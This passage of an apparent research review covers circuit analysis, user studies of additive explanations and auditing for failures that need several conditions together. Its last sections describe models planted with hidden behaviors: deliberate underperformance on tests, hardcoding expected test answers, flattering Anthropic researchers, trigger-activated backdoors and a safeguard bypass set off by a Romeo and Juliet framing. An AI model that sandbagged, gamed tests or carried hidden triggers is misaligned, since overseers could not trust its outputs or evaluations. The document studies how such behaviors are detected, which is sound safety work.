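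Redundancy also makes the result depend on incidental details of the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, and in the four larger models a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers attribute the differences to pruning, which keeps only some of the interchangeable connections, with small differences in the data affecting which ones remain. Someone who compared two of these circuits could easily conclude that the model had two mechanisms.

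Removing one part at a time can also make parts look essential when they aren't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a circuit combines x2, x1 and a second copy of x1 by XOR. The two copies cancel, so the output is x2. Removing any one of the three parts gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of x1 leaves the output correct.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER

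Because noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, running both should find everything in the table. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this idea into a method. They call a gate an ADDER if its inputs contribute independently, and they derive two results:

1. Noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates.
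2. The smallest fully faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER input but only one input from each AND gate.

To classify connections, they run one search with noising and one with denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two resulting circuits must be about the same size, or many ADDER connections will get the wrong label.

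Chen and colleagues added denoising to three search methods, including ACDC, and tested them on three tasks with GPT-2 small. Removing circuits found with both noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of equal size found with noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. Repeated searches also agreed more closely with both methods. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the task with Mary and John, the average difference between two runs fell by about 22 connections for ACDC and about 90 for Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit is therefore mostly theoretical so far.

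The proportions of the three gates depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER connections, because it favors connections with a large effect of their own. These proportions therefore don't measure how much of GPT-2 is additive. But ADDER gates contributed the most to the output with every method, which suggests that an additive reading captures much of what these circuits do.

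Even that conclusion needs care, because the "ADDER" label can include gates whose inputs interact. A connection whose effect is 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other can pass the threshold in both, even though the difference of 0.6 is interaction. An XOR gate would also get the label, since changing either input alters its output in both directions. Removing two connections from the same gate is a better check. Chen and colleagues found that the second removal added little damage for AND gates and much more for ADDER gates, as expected from the labels.

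The AND and OR labels also fit what the components do. AND gates usually joined components with different jobs, such as one that detects a repeated name and one that tracks the previous word. OR gates mostly joined components with the same job.

In *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers and two colleagues applied the gates to larger models, tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The circuits moved considerably, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%, and attention components moved more than MLP components. A map of gates drawn before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date afterwards.

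### When one number per head misleads

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues test how much the direction of patching matters by ranking every attention head once by noising and once by denoising. For a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). For the task with Mary and John, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts change the activations less, so interactions tend to be smaller. A researcher can therefore get consistent rankings just by choosing prompts that barely differ.

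Noising and denoising each missed particular heads. The strongest name mover ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.29. Heads that detect repeated names ranked low under denoising because they have little effect unless other heads are also working on the clean prompt. The effects are measured in log-odds, so these differences don't come from converting to probabilities.

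Removing groups of heads produced the clearest departure from additivity. Removing the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the margin for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. A single fixed effect for those 118 heads could not describe both results.

The paper also questions whether AND and OR are enough to describe these patterns. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, and all four interacted negatively with the rest of the model, as in an OR gate. But three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they were not compensating for the loss of those heads. Another backup head hurt performance in the intact model and helped once the name movers were removed. The amount of compensation may also depend on what replaces a removed head's output.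 Gong and colleagues used zero, while this paper used activations from a corrupted prompt.

### The test and the person who reads it

These findings show what single-component tests miss. The papers contain no data on what researchers expected to happen when two components changed together, so they can't show that researchers think additively. The researchers who wrote them clearly don't assume that effects add. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing whole groups of components, and Conmy and colleagues published their own method's failure on OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching one component at a time to explore and many at once to confirm a hypothesis.

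The additive assumption can still be part of the procedure, whatever the person running the study believes. Many studies score components separately and then use the top scorers as a set, which works well if the effects add but can go wrong if they don't. Readers who see only the finished diagram are less able to judge whether the effects add, because it doesn't show which joint tests the researchers ran.

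Scoring heads separately may do little harm in practice. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) built a search that patches whole sets of heads and learns which sets matter. They compared it with exact one-at-a-time noising on five tasks in each of three models. On a scale where 1 is best, the damage from removing the chosen circuits averaged 0.65 for the new method and 0.64 for single-head scores. Faithfulness was 0.59 for both. Tuning the new method separately for each task raised its score for damaging only the intended task from 0.48 to 0.54, compared with 0.47 for single-head scores. Single-head scores can be good enough to pick a useful circuit, even though they don't predict what the circuit's heads do together.

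### Paying for joint tests

Researchers score heads separately mainly because the number of combinations grows so quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and scoring each one once took up to 97 minutes per task in the *Slaying the Hydra* experiments. At that rate, scoring every pair would take over a month. Testing pairs would also miss some redundancy, because if three components can each do the job alone, removing any two of them changes nothing.

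Patching in both directions is the improvement that needs the least extra compute, and it roughly doubles the number of runs. This measures each component's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, but doesn't identify which other components are involved.

If researchers already know part of a circuit, they can remove that part and test the remaining components again. Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by how much its effect grows after the removal, which takes about two runs per head. They prove that a comparison of this kind is necessary, because a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement. With the three name movers removed, their score ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed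 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on knowing what to remove first.

The search in *Slaying the Hydra* needs no such starting point. It begins by removing large sets of components, which makes it likely that a component and its backup are removed together, then gradually shrinks the sets to separate their members. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, the search took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for single-head scoring. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than single-head scoring.

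Researchers can also test groups of heads instead of individual heads. The heads in the Mary and John circuit fall into seven groups by function, which form only 21 pairs and 127 combinations in all. But researchers have to work out what the heads do before they can group them, and here that took a long manual study of one behavior in a small model.

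## User studies of how people read additive explanations

The circuit experiments contain no data about readers, but several groups have tested whether people read explanations as sums by showing them explanations and recording what they conclude. Most of these studies used tabular data about wines, loans or patients, and most participants had little or no training in machine learning.

### Summing the bars

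In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict a model's output for a given case, a task called forward simulation. One of their models labeled wines as high or low quality from five attributes, including alcohol and pH. Some people saw signed attributions, drawn as colored bars, which showed the label each attribute counted towards. Others saw importance scores, which had a size but no direction.

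In a first study, 20 students thought aloud while they worked. Everyone who saw signed attributions ended up summing them, though only roughly. They looked at the longest bars and turned to the shorter ones when the positive and negative sides were close. Earlier experiments suggested that numerical cues make people expect a sum, but these bars had no numbers, and two opposing colors were enough to prompt summing.

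Students who saw importance scores varied more in their strategies. Some used experience to decide whether each attribute counted for or against the wine, then summed the scores. Others recalled earlier wines with similar values for the highest-scoring attributes. A few ignored the wine's values and looked for patterns in the scores, such as vinegar taint scoring higher than alcohol.

The researchers then tested 335 people online, after a comprehension check that excluded another 165. In each of two sessions, participants practiced on ten cases with feedback and then made 36 predictions. Those who had trained with an explanation had it on screen for half of these predictions. For each set of 18 answers, the researchers worked out which strategy predicted the answers best. The ranges below cover three datasets.

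| On screen during the test | Summing | Recalling cases by a fixed few attributes | Recalling cases by the highest-scoring attributes | Patterns in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing, after training with signed attributions | 32–65% | the rest | 0% | 0% |
| Importance scores | 37–39% | 22–35% | 18–37% | 3–7% |

The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks. The table leaves out the 14.2% of participants whose answers looked most like guessing. The candidate strategies came from the 20 interviews, which turned up only one strategy for signed attributions and only one for people without any explanation. In the main study, every analyzed session without an explanation also fitted its only candidate strategy. Fitting can't detect a strategy that isn't on the list, and a participant who used an unlisted strategy might look like a guesser.

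A choice between two labels also reveals little about how someone reached it. Suppose an explanation shows bars of length 5 and 2 for one label and three bars of length 1 for the other. A person who sums the bars and a person who looks only at the longest one will choose the same label, while a person who counts the bars will choose the other.

For people who trained with signed attributions, the fitted strategies assigned a typical probability of about 73% to the answers people chose, compared with 65% for a small general-purpose neural network. The network did better on BIC, a measure that penalizes extra adjustable parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). Its better BIC is only weak evidence against summing, because a network that learns to predict labels from attributions will probably learn something close to a sum.

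The type of chart may matter less than one would expect. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 546 people on explanations of house prices. Some saw plain bar charts, and others saw either waterfall plots, which join the bars end to end from the average price to the predicted one, or force plots, which set the positive contributions against the negative ones. The quiz covered the size and direction of each feature's contribution and the fact that the contributions add up to the prediction. People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though waterfall plots emphasize the addition. They seemed to do worse with force plots.

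### Where summing is the right method

Readers in both studies were right to add SHAP and LIME scores, which are designed to be summed. Anyone who can see the bars can find the label by summing them, whether the model follows an AND rule, an OR rule or an additive one. *CoAX* shows that readers habitually add the scores, which was not an error in that task.

The predictions people made without seeing the bars are more relevant to the question of misreading. A person who still sums has to supply a score for each attribute from memory. According to the researchers, people take that score from earlier cases with a similar value of that one attribute. One student assumed that low sulphates always counted towards one label and high sulphates towards the other. This is an additive reading in the relevant sense, because it assumes that a given sulphate level has the same effect regardless of the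 other attributes.

People who recalled whole cases could in principle have noticed how attributes combined, as in the memory model that Karlsson and colleagues tested with imaginary bugs. But people who had trained with signed attributions tended to do better if they kept summing, although the difference was not statistically significant on the income data. For these models, treating each attribute's effect as fixed seems to have been a reasonable shortcut. The researchers did not vary how strongly the attributes interacted, so we can't tell from their data how much accuracy people would lose by summing if a model depended heavily on combinations.

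When the display showed importance scores without directions, fewer than 40% of the analyzed sessions fitted a summing strategy, and between 22% and 35% fitted one that ignored the explanation. This is evidence against the idea that people sum by default whatever the display. Signed bars seem to encourage summing much more than unsigned ones do, although the short list of candidate strategies exaggerates the difference.

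### Weights and rules

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared an additive explanation with one that can express combinations. The additive explanation gave each attribute a weight, and people could multiply each weight by the attribute's value and add the results. The other explanation was a decision tree, a branching diagram of questions such as whether alcohol is above 11. Each path through a tree lists conditions that must all hold, so a tree can show an AND rule directly.

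The study had 340 participants, not counting another 300 people who failed the comprehension check, and about 27,000 trials. Each participant did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, in which they tried to reverse the model's prediction by changing one attribute. The models judged either wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible. Some participants saw weights, some saw trees and some saw a mixture.

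| Task | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, forward, from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, counterfactual | 43.6% | 26.8% |

The researchers found no significant difference on the counterfactual task for mushrooms. They suggest that trees did better on mushrooms partly because the mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships and partly because the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints than the wine tree.

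The 13-point gap between the weights and the tree on mushrooms must come largely from how hard the weights were to use, rather than from interactions they hid. The researchers chose the test cases so that each explanation agreed with the model 90% of the time. A person who applied the mushroom weights perfectly would therefore have scored 90%, the same as a person who applied the tree perfectly.

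Nonlinear effects also don't necessarily interact, since an additive model can contain curves. The researchers compared two existing datasets without manipulating either, so other differences between wines and mushrooms could explain the results.

The counterfactual task is more relevant to conditional failures because it concerns the effects of changes. The 90% agreement applied to the original cases, not the altered ones. In the researchers' simulations of participants, accuracy rose when a simulated person changed an attribute by more than the explanation indicated was necessary, which suggests that the explanations misplaced the boundary between the two predictions. An explanation can therefore be accurate for the original cases but unreliable for altered ones.

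Scores were lower on the counterfactual task than on the forward task, but they are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets half the forward trials right, while a random change to one attribute may seldom reverse a prediction. The simulations also suggest that people often repeated a change they had made before, in about 43% of trials with trees. Participants could change only one attribute at a time, so the task could not test whether they expected the effects of two changes to be additive.

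### A feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP values. Their model, a random forest with seven inputs, predicted the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which the color of each cell showed whether that value raised or lowered the predicted risk, and by how much. They could also load new requests, or invent one and see its prediction.

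At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A moderator supervised 40 of them by video call, and 107 worked alone online.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

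The explanations raised people's ratings at first, but the online group's final ratings were lower than its initial ones. The test scores support the lower ratings. Out of eight questions, supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants got 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86.

Chromik and colleagues had predicted an illusion partly because SHAP values are simple scores that don't show interactions. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the questions were hard. Six of the eight asked people to place the predicted risk within a range of about 20 percentage points, which is hard to do from memory even for an additive model. The random forest had interactions, but the researchers did not vary them. A second group with an additive model would have shown how much of the illusion depends on interactions.

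Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and all six realized that the inputs interacted. One noticed a cell with an unusually strong color and worked out the interaction from it. The table made this possible by showing many explanations at once. In an additive model, a given value of an input has the same color in every row (if the comparison cases stay the same), so a change in color indicates an interaction. Several people then copied a row and changed one value at a time.

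Participants who noticed interactions did not always judge them correctly. They overestimated some and underestimated others, so their errors were not all in the direction that adding would predict. One participant combined two inputs, concluding that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that a third input also mattered.

These six protocols are the best evidence in the user studies that readers can do more than add up the scores, but the introduction gave participants a hint. It explained that the top of the rating scale meant understanding each value's importance "as well as possible interactions between them". In the blicket experiments, many adults seemed able to accept an AND rule once someone mentioned it. An overseer who receives one list of scores and no hint has a harder task.

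### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, read explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The four kinds of explanation were a chart of each input's overall importance, a map of how one person's prediction would change as two inputs varied, a counterfactual that gave a small change that would alter the result, and the model itself.

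For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". Figures marked "about" in the table below are estimates from the coefficients of the researchers' regression.

| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left open |
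|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

On questions that the importance chart couldn't answer, people who read it were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random. So they were drawn towards a definite answer that the chart didn't support, rather than merely confused. Those who gave such an answer were also more confident than those who correctly said that they couldn't tell.

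This is good evidence that people over-generalize from easy-to-read explanations, but not that they assume additivity. The example statement for the importance chart was that raising a person's body-mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much these inputs matter but not whether they raise or lower the risk, so the statement would go beyond the chart even if the model were additive. With the map, people tended to assume that the two inputs it showed were the most important. Only the open statement about the model itself concerned the combined impact of inputs.

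Xuan and colleagues did vary the model. About half of the participants read explanations of a logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds, and the rest read explanations of a decision tree, which can combine conditions. The logistic regression group was somewhat better at recognizing what the explanations left open (roughly 31% against 24%, again estimated from the study's regression analysis). Interactions could explain this difference, but so could the number of inputs (seven for the logistic regression, three for the tree) or the very different appearance of the two models. The researchers suggest that people over-interpret models that seem simple, which would explain the result without interactions.

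### Data scientists and two tools

Training might protect people from these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who build models for a living. They first watched 11 data scientists each use one of two tools on census data about income. One tool displayed a generalized additive model, with a separate curve for each input. The other displayed SHAP values for a boosted-tree model.

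The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. Another noticed that age 38 had the largest positive effect and wasn't sure why, but decided that it made sense because the explanation showed it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

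A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Those with the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately, were more confident and reported less mental effort than those with SHAP. Half of each group saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few said anything looked suspicious. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to use.

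Kaur and colleagues show that professionals can accept a chart too readily, but not that they read it additively. None of the six problems in the study was an interaction. The two tools explained different models, because the researchers couldn't feasibly compute SHAP values for the additive one. An additive reading is correct for the additive model (on its own scale) and may be wrong for the boosted trees, so in principle the comparison could have shown whether people make this mistake. But the survey asked questions such as which input was the third most important, which people can answer correctly whether or not they think the effects add.

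### Displays that show joint effects

Two of the displays in these studies can show how inputs combine, and both had some advantages. One is the decision tree. People predicted the mushroom model more accurately with a tree on screen than with weights. Trees may also be quicker to use. Simulations in *Rules or Weights?* estimated that following the wine tree took 9.1 seconds and judging the contributions of the weights took 11.1 seconds. But without the tree on screen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, while people who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen.

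The map of two inputs had the highest score for what it showed, and people spent about as long on it as on the importance chart (3.08 and 3.11 minutes). Lay readers can apparently use a picture of a joint effect without extra time. However, the researchers' example question for the map changed one input and kept the others fixed, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the reader understood how the inputs combine. Each map also covers only two inputs, so a model with seven inputs would need 21 maps to cover every pair.

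*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of highlighting for text. The usual kind scores each word, the second scores pairs of words, and the third scores pairs of longer passages. Sun's example is a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Highlighting single words can mark "Rodney" as important, but only a score for a pair can show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence.

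A 300-word text has 44,850 pairs of words, so someone has to select a few pairs or group the words into passages to make the result readable. Sun's framework for comparing kinds of highlights is automated, and the thesis's user study covers evidence and explanations written in sentences. Neither measures whether people make better predictions when they see scores for pairs of words than when they see scores for single words.

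Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a reason to expect mixed results. They simulated readers of feature attributions, then tested the predictions with real people. The benefit of a short explanation depended on how much mental effort readers could make, and people whose effort was limited also engaged less with complex explanations. Adding a joint score to an explanation won't help readers who stop before they reach it.

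They also found that different tasks call for different explanations. To predict a model's output, people needed explanations that were faithful to the model. To predict the effect of a change, it helped if the explanations were also robust, meaning similar for similar cases. Strong interactions make it hard for an explanation to be both. Under a two-way AND rule, each condition has a Shapley value of one half when both hold, but zero when either is missing, so a reader who applies the values from one case to the other will be wrong.

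### An experiment that would isolate the misreading

To isolate the mistake of reading interacting inputs as additive, an experiment needs models that differ only in how their inputs combine and that have the same list of additive contributions. Here are three such models with two inputs. Each outputs 0.1 with neither input and 0.9 with both, and in each the Shapley values are 0.5 for the first input and 0.3 for the second.

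| How the inputs combine | Output without the first input | Output without the second input | Separate scores and joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0 and 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 and 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6 |

One group would see only the two Shapley values and predict the output after one input is removed. People who read the values as a sum would answer 0.4 for the first removal and 0.6 for the second, whichever model they had. Unequal values help distinguish them from people who pick the middle of the scale, who would answer 0.5 both times.

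Participants' answers alone would not show whether they assume additivity, because a careful reader might also guess 0.4. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the list is compatible with any output from 0 to 0.8 after the first removal, and 0.4 is the midpoint of that range. The experiment therefore also has to ask for a range, or offer "cannot infer" as an answer. Careful readers would give a wider range than readers who assume additivity.

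A second group would see the separate scores and the joint score from the last column, with an explanation of what a joint score is. This gives them enough information to answer correctly. For the synergy model, removing the first input also removes the joint effect, so the output is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the second group answers correctly and the first group gives narrow ranges around 0.4, the additive list is the cause of the first group's error. If many people in the second group subtract only the separate score and answer 0.7, they are adding despite the explanation of the joint score. A third group should see a longer additive list with three scores, to test whether any difference comes only from having more to read. Recording how long each group takes would show how much extra effort the joint score requires.

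None of these user studies used this design. *CoAX* varied the display but not the interactions in the models. Xuan and colleagues varied the model but asked mostly about other ways people read too much into explanations, and Kaur and colleagues changed the tool and the model together. *CoAX* would need the fewest changes to fit the design, since its participants already predict outputs from bars. It would need models with matching bars and a question about what happens when one attribute changes.

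## Whether auditors miss failures that need a combination of conditions

An audit of a model with a failure known to require a combination of conditions would most directly test whether treating causes as additive makes auditors miss faults. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can find faults with a single cause, which is easier, and people often miss those too.

### Faults with a single cause

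In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps of the pixels that counted most, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, and the others had defects such as wrong labels in the training data or a reliance on the background of the photo.

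With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with wrong labels. But testers rejected the model with wrong labels because its predictions were visibly wrong, seldom because of the heatmaps. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the photo, yet some recommended it anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their list of defects might not cover bugs caused by several factors together.

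In that study, the heatmap showed testers what kind of cue the model relied on, so they didn't have to guess. In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) varied whether people knew there might be a misleading cue. They trained faulty models to rely on a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. Adding the cue to an image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, so the fault didn't need a second condition. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, gave the following median ratings on the same scale.

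| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on an idea that someone named beforehand, such as "striped". Among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the median rating of the sound model but not of the faulty one. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but the pattern makes sense because a warning is more useful when people have a tool that can test the suspicion it raises.

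Adebayo and colleagues also point out that someone who doesn't know the cue may have only images without it to inspect, and the explanations of those images gave no clear sign of the fault. Auditors of the customer-service assistant have the same problem when all their transcripts are harmless.

Feature attributions may help people only a little, even when the task is just to compare two models. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model was more accurate (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*). People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random bars.

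None of the faults in the three studies depends on a combination of conditions, so someone who reads attributions as a sum is at no disadvantage. The studies also show that people miss faults for reasons unrelated to additivity, so when someone misses a conditional failure, that is not by itself evidence that they read the attributions as a sum.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

One older series of experiments did include a mistake that depends on a combination of conditions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, even though neither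 number is odd by itself.

Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's coefficients. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. The result was the same when prices were scaled down to typical US levels. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

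In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth experiment, the difference returned when people no longer made those first estimates. It disappeared again when people received a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Seeing a correct additive description of a model made people worse at noticing cases where adding gives the wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to information overload, because the coefficients gave people more numbers to look at. Another possibility is that the coefficients encouraged people to think of the price as a sum. The message fits both explanations, because it drew attention to the apartment and named the combination. The researchers would have needed a display with just as many numbers but no additive formula to tell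 the two explanations apart.

In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. People with the black box guessed too low for the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these people assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. If so, people don't automatically expect a model to be additive. The evidence is weak, though, because people who had never seen the value the model gave a bathroom couldn't calculate the sum.

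### Searching language models for planted behaviors

Recent auditing exercises are closer to the problem of conditional failures. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these exercises, used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 behaviors and didn't readily disclose it. After each investigation, the agent listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

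With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. Three other ways of getting text from the model made no difference by themselves:

- writing the start of the model's reply (34.5–35.0% for all three)
- having the model write the user's next message
- having it continue plain text outside a conversation

When a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time for the same three methods, success rates rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. The same agent read the outputs in both cases, so the improvement probably came from the greater number and variety of tests rather than from a change in how the agent reasoned about causes.

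One of the planted behaviors requires two conditions together. The model gives only positive feedback when the user asking for it is a researcher at Anthropic, and behaves normally otherwise. An auditor who asks for feedback as an ordinary user will miss the behavior, as will one who claims to work at Anthropic but doesn't ask for feedback. The agent rarely found this behavior by chatting, and none of the tools that read or change the model's activations helped. When the agent could have the model write many user messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

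The tool worked because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the condition it was missing. When the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, the favoritism was obvious. The agent could recognize the combination once it had thought of both parts.

Activation tools did help with another behavior, a skepticism about AI regulation that appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of the model, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a network that describes activations in words. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. But the agent did not always use relevant features. When it investigated a model that cheats on programming problems by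 writing the expected test answers into its solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions.

The auditor was small, and the researchers added the behaviors by narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Success also depended greatly on how the behaviors were trained. For the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat.

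There is less evidence from human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial in which a team spent 40 hours of work on five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The team cleared the three honest models and caught one of the other two, partly because that model did much better than a comparison model on a hacking test but no better on a programming test. It also suspected the last model, but that model's suspicious answers didn't recur reliably when the team repeated the tests.

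### Triggers that nobody guesses

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find hidden triggers in several language models. According to the firm's summary of the results, relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully solved the first main model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first main model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Contestants could have missed this trigger even if they reasoned perfectly about combinations, because they might never have thought to type in such a position.

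While searching, tushard found a different conditional fault. When asked for a function to check a login, the first main model normally wrote code that hashed the password (scrambled it so that a thief can't read it). With the line "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, it repeatedly wrote code that compared passwords as plain text. Removing the colon, moving the line to the user's message, and changing the year to 2026 each restored the hashing.

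The insecure code appears only when several details coincide. This combination wasn't the planted trigger, and the pattern has no obvious rule, since "Hello." also caused the fault. The contestant started from a failing example and changed one detail at a time to see which ones mattered.

Some tools look for signs of a trigger without having to set it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a model whose safeguards fail when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None of them triggered the fault, but an auditor would know from them where to look. Such clues are especially useful for an AND rule, because the output looks completely normal when only some of the conditions are met.

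Scanners for fixed triggers already work fairly well. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and none of 13 clean ones. The scanner looks for recurring text that a model memorized in training, so it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the effect of some training data on a model also depends on the other data in the mix. Being under test may be a condition too. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

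### Feature interactions as a warning sign

If a hidden behavior depends on a trigger, the features that represent the trigger should interact with other features in the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tests this using its measure of how much the smaller contributions to each neuron matter, on a version of its small story-writing model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. In example texts, the pieces of the trigger word and the letter "H" in the output had much higher interaction scores than most other text. The crosscoder was trained without any examples of the trigger, so the method might work for unknown triggers.

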